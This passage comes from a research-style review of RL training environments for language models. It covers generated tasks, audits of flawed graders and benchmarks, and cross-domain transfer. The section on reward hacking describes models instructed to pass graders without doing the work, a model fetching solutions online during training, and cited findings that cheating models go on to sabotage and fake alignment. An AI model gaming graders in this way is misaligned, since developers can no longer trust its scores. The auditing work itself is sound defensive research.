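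Larger models often benefited more. Envs-FORGE raised scores on an older set of Terminal-Bench tasks by 6.8 points for the 4B model and 9.2 for the 35B model. SPADE's average gain was 5.2 points at 4B and 8.1 at 30B. This is encouraging for developers of large models, but even the largest model tested is small, and the trend could reverse once a model can solve most of the tasks a generator produces.

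Generated tasks can be difficult for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62.6% of Agent World Model's tasks and GPT-5.1 solved 36.1%. Of the tasks that required more than ten tool calls, 69% were solved by neither model. In a set of Agent-World tasks, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro solved most tasks in only one of ten attempts. A 10% pass rate is well suited to training by the standards of the practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed. But a low pass rate can also mean that a task is faulty, and stronger models have appeared since these tests.

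A harder problem is that a frontier developer has no stronger model to build its environments. GPT-5 was much stronger than the Qwen3 models it wrote tasks for, whereas a leading model must write tasks that are hard for itself. It can do this if it has information that the solver lacks. Agent-World's builder has the answer before it writes the question, and a builder that breaks a working system has the details of what it broke. DeepSeek has used generated environments of this general kind for much larger models than those in these experiments.

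Such methods can make a familiar task longer or hide more of the information, but they don't give the model building the environment knowledge it lacks. A model that misunderstands how insurers settle a claim may build an environment that runs without errors but rewards the wrong settlement. In their survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that researchers have established ways to check whether an environment works correctly, but have done much less to measure its variety, complexity and realism. Without such measurements, a developer cannot easily tell how many new skills its generated environments cover.

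## Audits of graders and tasks

An environment can run without errors and still score work wrongly, whether a person or a model built it. A grader makes a false positive when it accepts incorrect work and a false negative when it rejects correct work. In the calendar example, accepting a repair that works only for the three dates in the tests would be a false positive, and rejecting a sound repair because a test expects a particular function name would be a false negative. If the instruction is blank or the software will not start, the task itself is broken, and no attempt can earn a fair score however good the tests are.

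Different kinds of grader tend to make different errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers in mathematics often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, while models used as judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

### Why hard tasks need better graders

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right attempts and 3% of wrong ones. How much of its reward goes to wrong work depends on how often the model really solves the task:

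| Out of 1,000 attempts | True solve rate 5% | True solve rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right attempts | 50 | 500 |
| Right attempts accepted | 45 | 450 |
| Wrong attempts accepted | 28.5 | 15 |
| Share of rewards going to wrong work | 39% | 3% |

The same grader is tolerable on the easier task but poor on the harder one, where there are 19 wrong attempts for every right one. On the harder task, it could accept only about 0.16% of wrong attempts if their share of accepted attempts were to fall to 3%. With this grader, a model that never solved the task would still have a 3% pass rate, which meets the minimum set by several of Barber and Denain's interviewees.

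Random errors do less damage than one would expect from the 39%. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, so learning depends on the gap between the rewards for right and wrong work. Here right attempts earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.03, a gap of 0.87, compared with 1 for a perfect grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that with such errors, the training signal is proportional to this gap. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added artificial errors to programming tasks and found, as the theory predicts, that training makes the model worse when the gap falls below zero, meaning that the grader accepts wrong work more often than right work.

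Errors do more harm when they all favour the same kind of work, as with the judge that always chose the longer answer. If all 28.5 false positives come from one shortcut that the grader always accepts, the shortcut earns 1 each time, while honest correct work earns only 0.9. Training therefore favours the shortcut, and the 3% error rate climbs. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which learn such cheating in a developer's own coding environments go on to misbehave more broadly, including by sabotage and by faking agreement with their training.

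False negatives and broken tasks mainly waste compute. At Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task, if 10% of a set of 500,000 tasks were broken, they would waste $120 million. A developer can avoid much of this by trying each task first and discarding those with no successes, as DeepSeek does after 100 attempts. But if the grader used for this filter accepts 3% of wrong attempts at random, an impossible task has a 95% chance of being marked as solved at least once in 100 attempts.

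### Defects in coding benchmarks

The most thorough audits are of benchmarks, which developers use to test models, not to train them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious defects in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required details of one particular solution, in 18.8% they checked for features that the instruction didn't mention, and 5.1% had other problems. In one task, the instruction described one bug but the tests covered three, because the original programmer had fixed all three together.

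OpenAI picked tasks that a model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it does imply that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were defective. Three experts had checked each task before the benchmark came out in 2024, but they missed these defects or let them through.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark by both AI agents and people. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classing 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little,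 which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure may be higher.

The best models were scoring 80.3% by then, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some defects make a task easier, and a model can also guess an unstated requirement or remember it from pre-training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it drew on the release notes of the software it was repairing.

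*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. The total of 480 is far above OpenAI's estimate, partly because it includes many tasks with only small corrections to their grading files, which OpenAI might not have counted as broken.

| Main defect | Usual effect | Tasks repaired or removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading software or setup | Right work fails | 247 |
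| Tests require something the instruction never states | Right work fails | 141 |
| Tests check too little | Wrong work passes | 34 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | Task is too easy | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | Right work fails | 15 |
| Other | Varies | 21 |

Most of these defects caused correct work to fail. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Before the repairs, no system had solved 18 of them. Afterwards, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. In one case, the only obstacle had been that the instructions didn't say how to shorten an application's name. A developer training a model on such a task would have seen a pass rate of zero and probably concluded that the task was too hard for the model.

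Tasks can also deteriorate after release. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which people and models had both reviewed before publication. Of the 28, 57% had instructions that did not match the tests, 43% relied on software packages or websites that had changed, and 29% allowed too little memory, time or other computing resources (some tasks had more than one defect). Developers therefore need to keep checking an environment that depends on the outside world for as long as they use it.

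### Graders under deliberate attack

People reading a task can more easily see that its test is too strict than that it is too lenient, so auditors check for leniency by telling a strong model to earn full marks without doing the work. They call the task hackable if the model succeeds. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report such an audit in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They ran three leading models, which could not see the graders' code, on 1,860 command-line tasks from five collections. They counted 409 tasks (22%) as hackable, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. A judging model decided which successes were cheats, and people who checked the first 49 environments it had marked found no mistakes.

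The figure for Terminal-Bench 2.0 is uncertain. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), reports the same 3,632 successful cheats but only 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968, and only 13 out of 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Both papers count 238 hackable tasks in SETA, a collection that models generated for training. The whole difference is in the Terminal-Bench family, and it probably comes from how the researchers counted tasks that appear in several collections.

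A more exact check is possible for bug repairs, because auditors can run an accepted program beside the reference solution and compare the results. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of the tasks accepted a repair that behaved differently from the reference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. Both attackers could see part of the reference solution. Without that help, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%. The rate of hackable tasks therefore depends on the attacker as well as the tests, and it will tend to rise as models improve even if the tasks don't change. Some of the differing repairs may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on cases that the bug report describes gives 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5.

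The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4. The later comparison showed that three of the 14 supposedly hackable tasks accepted only the correct repair, which the attacker had submitted as a cheat.

SWE-Bench Pro V2 still had these gaps after human repair. When Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of its tasks, the tests for 23 of them accepted a wrong solution. Dan and colleagues had removed tasks when they noticed that the tests were too weak, but chose not to write new tests, apart from one added check.

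Models that are trying to do the job cheat much less often than models told to cheat. On DeepSWE, the benchmark of long software jobs, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 8% of tasks. But among 1,344 accepted solutions from five leading models' ordinary runs, the audit confirmed 12 as wrong, or 0.9%, which is a minimum because it left out doubtful cases. Ordinary benchmark runs also understate the risk in training, where reinforcement learning makes any shortcut the grader accepts more common.

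### Defects in training sets

Fewer audits cover training data. Rajan ran the same comparison on attempts that had passed their tests in three open training sets, then had models judge whether each difference was a real mistake.

| Training set | Accepted attempts compared | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces | 384 | 2.3% |

These rates are far below the 39% in the example. If the model solved about 31% of tasks, the example's grader would give 6.9% of its rewards to wrong work. The sets may therefore contain mostly tasks that suited the models, or their tests may be better than the example's. No person checked the verdicts. A second model reviewed SWE-smith and rejected most of the same attempts, plus some others. Counting every attempt that either review rejected would raise the rate to 10.5%. Rajan did not test whether removing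 the wrong attempts improves training, but cites *Arctic-SWE*, a 2026 project that strengthened the tests in three training sets and reported gains.

Zarov and colleagues give a rare account of audits during a training run. Their company, General Reasoning, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work in teams of agents, using 147 environments. Every one to three days, the team examined between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. The team looked for suspicious commands and for many sessions ending on the same score, and reconstructed the best-scoring work in each environment to see what it did. Over the run, the team made 305 fixes to the code of 114 environments. The table shows some of the classes of fixes, which overlap.

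| Defect | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed the answer or hidden tests | 60 |
| Technical failures ended sessions early | 49 |
| Wrong scoring, or tasks that no attempt could pass | 34 |
| Giving the same answer every time earned much of the score | 16 |
| Work meant to be original relied on existing programs | 15 |
| The model could find the solution in files or online | 14 |
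| A judging model failed to return a usable verdict | 11 |

Each count is the number of environments, not tasks, with a given defect, so the counts cannot be compared directly with the benchmark rates. More environments had leaks than weak tests. In one environment, a program that reported an error for every input earned 75% of the best honest score, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that result.

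Public training sets had similar faults. In 519 of 2,698 MiMo coding tasks, the environment still contained the finished code. R2E-Gym included problems with blank instructions. Blocking one leak often led the model to another. After the team removed later versions of the code from one set of tasks, the model fetched the solution from the internet in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest.

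Many kinds of defect appeared during training before anyone had noticed them in the code. A developer that audits an environment only when buying or building it will probably miss such defects.

### Models that attack and repair graders

Since models are good at finding weaknesses, developers can also use them to make repairs. The method of Zeng and colleagues works as follows:

1. The system moves the grader to a separate computer and passes it only the files that the task asks for, so that the model under test cannot alter the grader.
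2. An attacking model, which can read the grader's code, tries to earn full marks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, a second model changes the grader or the list of files it accepts.
4. A reviewer model checks that the change has not altered the task. Known good solutions must still pass, and a model that has not seen the grader must be able to solve the task from the instruction.
5. The attacker tries again on the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

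The researchers used fairly weak models for these steps, mostly GPT-5.6-Luna, then tested the repaired graders against stronger models. This imitates a developer preparing tasks for a model that does not exist yet. The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 before and after the graders were repaired.

| Tasks | Honest attempts accepted | Successful attacks, grader hidden | Successful attacks, grader visible |
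|---|---|---|---|
| 102 from Terminal-Bench | 93% → 91% | 70% → 12% | 99% → 63% |
| 155 from SETA | 95% → 90% | 90% → 35% | 99% → 74% |
| 53 from KernelBench (programs for graphics chips) | 99% → 98% | 93% → 0% | 98% → 81% |

The repairs worked well against an attacker that could not see the grader, but much less well against one that could. A model in training normally cannot read the grader's code, but it makes thousands of attempts and learns from the scores, so it may discover weaknesses that an attacker with three attempts would miss. Using more computing power for repairs helped, though with diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, the success rate of attackers that could see the grader fell from 96% after the first step to 77% after two rounds of repair, 67% after ten and 63% after fifteen.

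Without the checks in step 4, the share of honest attempts that passed fell to 71%, because the repair model blocked cheats by making the tests too strict. Zhong and colleagues saw the same problem in their earlier system. When they checked repairs against only one reference solution, the repair model banned a legitimate programming technique that the reference did not use. Neither group trained a model on the repaired tasks, so it is still unclear how much the repairs would reduce cheating in training.

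### What people still confirm

Models are less reliable at judging repairs than at proposing them. In Rajan's experiment, a model wrote new tests to block known cheats, but 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result also rejected the correct solution. A judging model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan's June version had relied on the judge and reported that nine of 11 tasks were repaired.

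Software caught these mistakes automatically. Rajan's later system keeps a test only if the correct solution passes it and the wrong one fails, and it produced such tests for 290 of 324 wrong repairs in SWE-smith's data. Auditing can therefore be largely automatic where a trusted solution exists. But new tasks at the limit of a model's ability may not have one, and if a model writes both the solution and the test, the same misunderstanding can affect both, as in DeepSeek's generated environments.

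People also decide what a task ought to require. Buchanan and colleagues compared their automatic audit of Terminal-Bench with the final list of repairs. Of the tasks the audit flagged, 57% were on the list, and it flagged 71% of the tasks on the list. Maintainers made the final decisions, but the audit had helped produce the list, so these figures probably overstate its accuracy. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. A judging model audited 100 candidate tasks in repeated rounds, reviewers repaired them, and 82 remained. Some decisions require knowledge of a field. Rajan found a scientific grader that accepted a map with values 34% too high, and tightening the grader required judging how much error the scientific method allows.

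These audits have taken modest human effort so far. In the audit by Dan and colleagues, 23 engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether the flagged defects were real and correcting instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, then had to solve each task whose instruction had been corrected. Averaged over all 731 tasks, 404 hours is about 33 minutes per task, or $83 at an assumed $150 an hour. That is small compared with Mechanize's estimate of the cost of training on a task. At the same rate, auditing 500,000 tasks would take about 140 engineers working for a year.

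This estimate is for coding, where tests run in seconds and engineers are plentiful. If a specialist needed a full day per task, auditing the same number of tasks would occupy 2,000 specialists for a year. One audit also isn't enough, since Sonnet 5.5 found more than twice as many hackable tasks as Sonnet 4 in the same benchmark. Developers will have to recheck tasks more often if models improve faster.

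## Experiments on whether reinforcement learning transfers between domains

Transfer is improvement on kinds of task that were not in the training. The stronger it is, the fewer tasks a developer must pay to have built and checked. Suppose a developer wants a model to work in 50 fields and needs 10,000 tasks for each field it trains on. If every field needs its own tasks, the developer needs 500,000, which cost $500 million at $1,000 each. If training in five fields improves the model enough in the other 45, the developer needs only 50,000 tasks, which cost $50 million. Strong transfer would also reduce the need for scarce specialists. A developer could train a model on mathematics and code, where programs grade the work and models can build many of the tasks, and expect it to improve somewhat in fields such as dentistry or insurance.

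### Mathematics, code, puzzles and tables

The most direct test is to train copies of one model in different domains and test every copy in all of them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, using the 7-billion and 32-billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They trained each copy on 3,000 problems from one of six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables, and "simulation", in which the model predicts what a program will do without running it.

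Scores in mathematics, code and science improved even when Qwen was trained in another domain, while scores on logic, simulation and tables mostly improved only after training in that same domain. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training included far more mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring those abilities out. Training in other domains raised scores on easy mathematics and coding tests more than on hard ones, and had almost no effect on the hardest. A copy trained on all 18,000 problems did about as well in each domain as the copy trained only on that domain.

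*Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on the 7B model with three domains. The table shows the change in average score, in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics tests | Code tests | Puzzle tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.0 | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | +6.5 | +13.5 |
| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | +52.9 |

Here training on mathematics or code seems to help with puzzles, which is unexpected given Cheng and colleagues' results. But much of this gain comes from a single test of logic-grid puzzles. The base model, which had only been pre-trained, scored 0.3% on that test before training on code and 31.2% after. The instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, scored 31.5% without this reinforcement learning and 32.1% after training on code. The base model's gain probably came from learning to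 give its answers in a format the test could score.

Some transfer remained when training started from the instruct version. Training on ordinary mathematics problems raised its score on puzzles about who is lying from 10.1% to 25.0%. Training on puzzles of this kind raised it to 99.1%, so the gain from mathematics was about a sixth as large.

### Changes in format that look like changes in skill

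Scores can also fall because of a test's format. Li and colleagues trained the base model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its average score on two tests of Python programming fell from 67.5% to 29.6%. The same training lowered the instruct version's average only from 72.9% to 70.5%. Training the base model on ordinary mathematics problems raised its score on one of the Python tests from 70.1% to 82.0% but lowered its score on the other from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests ask for short programs, so the model's new way of answering probably suited the layout of one test and not the other.

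The template, the fixed text that surrounds each question, provides an even clearer case. After training on the puzzles about liars, the instruct version scored 73.2% on a standard mathematics test when the questions were in the template used for training. With the same weights, it scored 1.8% on the same questions in Qwen's usual template.

Developers can fix most problems of this kind with little additional data. DeepSeek needed only several thousand examples to correct the style of R1's answers, and a training set with varied formats would probably prevent many of the losses. A drop or rise in scores in a transfer experiment therefore doesn't always show whether a developer needs thousands of new tasks.

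### Law, medicine and finance

Transfer to professional work matters more commercially than transfer to puzzles. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 open-weight models trained with reinforcement learning with their versions before that training, using 16 benchmarks that included medical, legal and financial questions. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere.

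Those averages depend heavily on a few extreme results. Eight of the 18 models got worse in the domain they were trained in. Outside the training domain, three models account for the whole average loss, and the other 15 gained 1.3 points on average. The median change was a gain of 1.7 points inside the training domain and a loss of 2.5 outside it. Results also differed sharply between two models trained with Absolute Zero's self-play method. The 7B version gained 30.1 points in coding and lost 23.3 elsewhere, while the 14B version gained 25.0 in coding and 24.3 elsewhere.

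Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points on mathematics and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on the professional and factual questions. Because these models also differed in their training methods and data, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of a 1.5B model themselves, each on 40,000 problems from one domain. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points there and lost 1.8 elsewhere, improving at code but getting worse on the professional questions. The third copy, trained on a mixture of other subjects, improved at mathematics but got worse on the professional benchmarks that counted as its own domain.

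That last result suggests that "professional knowledge" is not a single domain in the way that mathematics is. The same method can solve many equations, but knowing how to value a bond is little help in working out which precedent governs a contract. One of the 18 open models, an 8B model trained on finance, also got worse on legal and medical questions, and its score on a test of checking statements against tables fell from 64% to 48%. If this pattern holds for stronger models, each profession will need at least some training tasks of its own.

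However, the 1.5B model is a hard case for transfer because it had already learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and may therefore have had few general improvements left to make. When Hu and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on mathematics instead, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 in other domains. Transfer also depends on the length of training. During their mathematics training, the gap between gains in mathematics and in other domains widened before levelling off. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a model only on difficult mathematics. It scored higher on a competition test than a model trained on mixed difficulty (58.4% against 52.1%), but lower on an easy coding test (73.1% against 82.3%), where its score began to collapse about 100 steps into the run.

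### Opposite results from the same training data

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics. On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. The table gives selected scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | Gemma 3 12B |
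|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| Competition programming | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Questions about a passage | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

The two models differ in training as well as family, because Qwen was a base model and Gemma had already been through instruction training. On questions about a passage, mathematics training brought Qwen roughly to where Gemma began, which again looks like learning to answer in the expected way. Qwen's drop on tool calling also seems to reflect how it answered. When asked for five facts about axolotls, the trained model made the right call, but it then invented a continuation of the conversation and repeated the call, and the grader marked the answer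 wrong.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also offers an explanation that goes beyond format. A model has several strategies for a problem, and reinforcement learning changes how often it picks each one. In the simplest version of the theory, training leaves only the strategies that the training problems favoured most, in the same proportions to one another as before. If the model carries out every strategy perfectly, then on a new task:

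chance of success after training = share of strategies that are favoured and work / share that are favoured

The following invented example applies this to two models facing the same planning task after the same mathematics training.

| Strategy | Favoured by mathematics training | Works on the planning task | Model A uses it | Model B uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search through the options | Yes | Yes | 40% | 20% |
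| Set up equations | Yes | No | 20% | 30% |
| Act out the plan in words | No | Yes | 10% | 40% |
| Guess from a similar case | No | No | 30% | 10% |

Before training, model A succeeds 50% of the time (40 + 10) and model B 60% (20 + 40). Afterwards, each uses only the first two strategies. Model A's success rate rises to 67% (40/60) because it has mostly stopped guessing, while model B's falls to 40% (20/50) because it no longer uses the method behind most of its successes. Neither model has learned or forgotten how to do anything.

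Real training does not eliminate strategies so completely, but there is some evidence that it narrows them. The researchers had GPT-5.6-Luna classify the methods Qwen used in 16 answers to each of 240 questions, both before and after training. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. For one programming problem, half of the answers searched a sorted list for the nearest value before mathematics training, and all 16 did afterwards.

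### Drawing out a skill and teaching a new one

If reinforcement learning mostly changes which existing strategies a model chooses, a modest number of tasks could be enough to improve skills the model already partly has, but reinforcement learning would be a poor way to teach it new ones. Researchers try to distinguish improving existing skills from teaching new ones by allowing many attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average will almost always fail a single try, but has a 64% chance of at least one success in 1,024. If training raises the single-try score without enlarging the set of problems the model can solve in 1,024 tries, it has probably drawn out a skill the model already had.

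In this experiment, mathematics training raised Qwen3-14B's single-try score on AIME 2024 from 15.7% to 33.5%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries fell from 90.0% to 83.3%, or by two problems out of 30. On BoxNet, a task the model rarely solved, the single-try score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues likewise found that training on logic-grid puzzles enlarged the set of puzzles their models could solve.

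The BoxNet result may reflect a higher success rate on problems the model could already solve, rather than a new skill. If training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, its chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries rises from about 10% to 64%. The trained Qwen model may not have learned new methods either. About 13% of its answers used a method that did not appear among the original model's 16 answers to the same question, but 16 answers are too few to show that the original model never used it.

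Training in a related domain can lead a model to use a rare skill often enough for developers to train that skill directly. But practice in mathematics will not teach a model which documents a particular insurer requires. The model must already have that information from pre-training or find it in the environment.

Cheng and colleagues review earlier studies which found that Qwen models' mathematics scores rise even when rewards are given at random or for wrong answers. Such training cannot have taught the models any mathematics, which is some evidence that reinforcement learning draws out abilities they already had. The effect is much smaller in other model families. Since most of the transfer experiments use Qwen models, they may overstate how easily training in one domain improves mathematics in models generally.

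### Many small environments

A developer could also train a model on hundreds of narrow skills in the hope that it learns something common to them. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built the 400 environments that later served as the comparison for SPADE. Each environment is a program that generates problems of adjustable difficulty and checks the answers. In one, the model sorts a list of numbers, and the list gets longer as the model improves. Another generates a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to recover the original, so the program never has to solve the problem itself. Once the model answers at least 90% of the hardest current problems correctly, the environment adds a harder level.

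The main experiment started from a 1.5B model that had trained for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on a large, varied set of problems, until its progress flattened. Training in all 400 environments then raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, code and logic by 3.4 points. Continuing to train on the original data instead added 0.5 points and used more than three times as much computing power. Progress had flattened because the original data no longer provided enough useful problems, although the model could still improve.

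The new environments also adjusted their difficulty, so this gain cannot be attributed to breadth alone. A separate experiment varied the number of training environments, up to 256, and tested the models on 50 others. Results improved with each increase. The test environments came from the same designers and resembled the training ones in style, so this was an easier kind of transfer than moving from mathematics to law.

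Producing 400 programs takes relatively little human effort. In another comparison, models trained in them scored about two points higher than models trained on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems that cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 GPU-hours to build. A few hundred well-chosen environments can therefore be effective training for self-contained reasoning problems. The result is weaker evidence about office work, where a new environment may have its own software, documents and rules.

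### Transfer in work with tools

Many kinds of work involve using tools, so skill with tools may transfer better than subject knowledge does. *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to run Python code while solving mathematics problems, then tested them on three sets of more general science and reasoning questions. The 7B model averaged 44.7% without the tool, 38.7% with the tool but no training in its use, and 53.2% after the mathematics training. The corresponding averages for the 32B model were 51.8%, 46.6% and 62.0%.

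An untrained model did worse with the tool than without it, and training in one subject made the tool useful in others. The size of the gain is approximate because the untrained scores come from instruct versions of the models, while the training started from base models. Many of the test questions also require calculation, such as finding the pressure of a gas in a chemical reaction, so a Python tool helps with them much as it does with mathematics.

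The experiments with Agent World Model and SPADE showed that, for longer tasks, training in generated applications improves a model's performance in unfamiliar ones, especially those similar to the training applications. But the applications stayed within a broad kind of work, so the experiments did not test whether, for example, learning to repair software makes a model better at settling insurance claims.

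### Whether buying environments implies weak transfer

Some people infer weak transfer from what developers buy, an argument associated with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They argue that if training on code made a model good at everything else, laboratories would not pay for copies of Excel and Salesforce to train models on each office skill separately. One reply is that tasks from the target field can be worth buying even when transfer is good, because they still work better than tasks from elsewhere.

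A rough calculation shows how far the reply reaches. Suppose a developer wants to improve a model's handling of insurance claims. It can train on an insurance task that it has to buy or on a coding task that it already owns, and training on either costs $2,400 in computing power, as Mechanize estimates. If the coding task improves insurance work 80% as much as the insurance task does, the developer would have to spend $3,000 on coding tasks to match one insurance task. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $600 for the insurance task. In general:

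highest price worth paying = $2,400 × (1 / transfer rate − 1)

| Transfer from coding to insurance | Highest price worth paying for an insurance task |
|---|---|
| 95% | $126 |
| 80% | $600 |
| 55% | $1,964 |
| 40% | $3,600 |
| 11% | $19,418 |

Large purchases of tasks in new fields are good evidence against nearly perfect transfer but weak evidence about anything short of it. At the prices that Barber and Denain report, paying $200 for a task implies only that transfer is below about 92%, and paying $2,000 implies that it is below about 55%. These limits also assume that the developer still has coding tasks from which the model can learn. Once the model has solved most of them, buying tasks in a new field makes sense at any level of transfer. Strong transfer makes each set of tasks more valuable, because one set then improves the model in several fields, although the developer needs fewer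 sets.

Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for environments, also described partial transfer, telling Kantrowitz that "some amount of generalization happens" but that there are "fundamental limitations". Scale sells environments, so limited transfer is good for its business. Rane said that developers' models were diverging, with some laboratories concentrating on coding and others on business or consumer use. Weak transfer would make that choice of focus matter more, but the laboratories may just be pursuing different customers.

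### From small open models to frontier training

The experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and most runs trained on one to three domains. Frontier developers start with much larger models and train them on many domains together. Their pre-training covers more subjects in more depth, which should leave more partly learned skills for reinforcement learning to draw out. But their models have been through several rounds of post-training, so they already answer in the right format and use tools competently, and those were the gains that transferred most easily in the small experiments.

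Comparisons between small models of different sizes do not settle which effect is larger. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found much the same pattern of transfer in 7B and 32B models. Among the open models Hu and colleagues compared, larger size increased gains inside the training domain more than gains outside it. Most of the tests also ask for a short answer or a short program, unlike current frontier work, where tasks that take hours depend on planning, noticing mistakes and recovering from them. Those habits might transfer between professions better than factual knowledge does, but short questions would barely measure them.

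Transfer is also hard to predict from early in a run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* fitted curves to Qwen's scores over the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The curves predicted the later mathematics scores well but were much less reliable for coding and planning. A frontier developer could measure transfer better by leaving one profession's tasks out of an otherwise normal training run and comparing the result with a run that included them. The difference would show how much those tasks add to a model trained on everything else, which the developer needs to know when deciding whether to commission more.

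## Environments for training AI to do machine learning research

If skills transfer poorly between professions, a model needs training tasks from law, insurance and dentistry to work in all three. A loop in which AI improves AI software needs a much narrower range of tasks, because it depends directly on only one profession, machine learning research. A developer could focus on building environments for that one job. The success of this approach would depend mostly on how much of the job a grader can score and how much each attempt costs.

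### Which parts of research a grader can score

In some research problems, someone has already chosen the question and a score to measure progress. In a nanoGPT speedrun, for example, the aim is to train a small language model to a fixed loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) in the least time. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments of this kind, according to Barber and Denain. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of research tasks for testing agents, includes improving an image classifier's accuracy on a style of picture that was missing from its training data.

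| Research activity | What a grader can measure | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Making training code faster | Time to reach a fixed loss | Whether the speed-up holds for larger models |
| Lowering loss with fixed computing power | Loss on hidden text | Whether the model is more useful |
| Reproducing a published result | Match with the published numbers | Whether the result was worth reproducing |
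| Planning an experiment | Share of a rubric's criteria that the plan meets | Whether the experiment would work |
| Choosing a question | Very little until someone has done the work | Most of the value of the choice |
| Judging whether a result matters | How much other researchers use it, years later | Good results that others overlooked |

Tasks that look more open-ended may not be much easier to grade. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) used a model to turn job postings for machine learning researchers in finance, robotics and drug development into 30 test tasks. The agent must submit a written report, charts and a file of measurements. A program can read the measurements, but a judge must assess the quality of the report.

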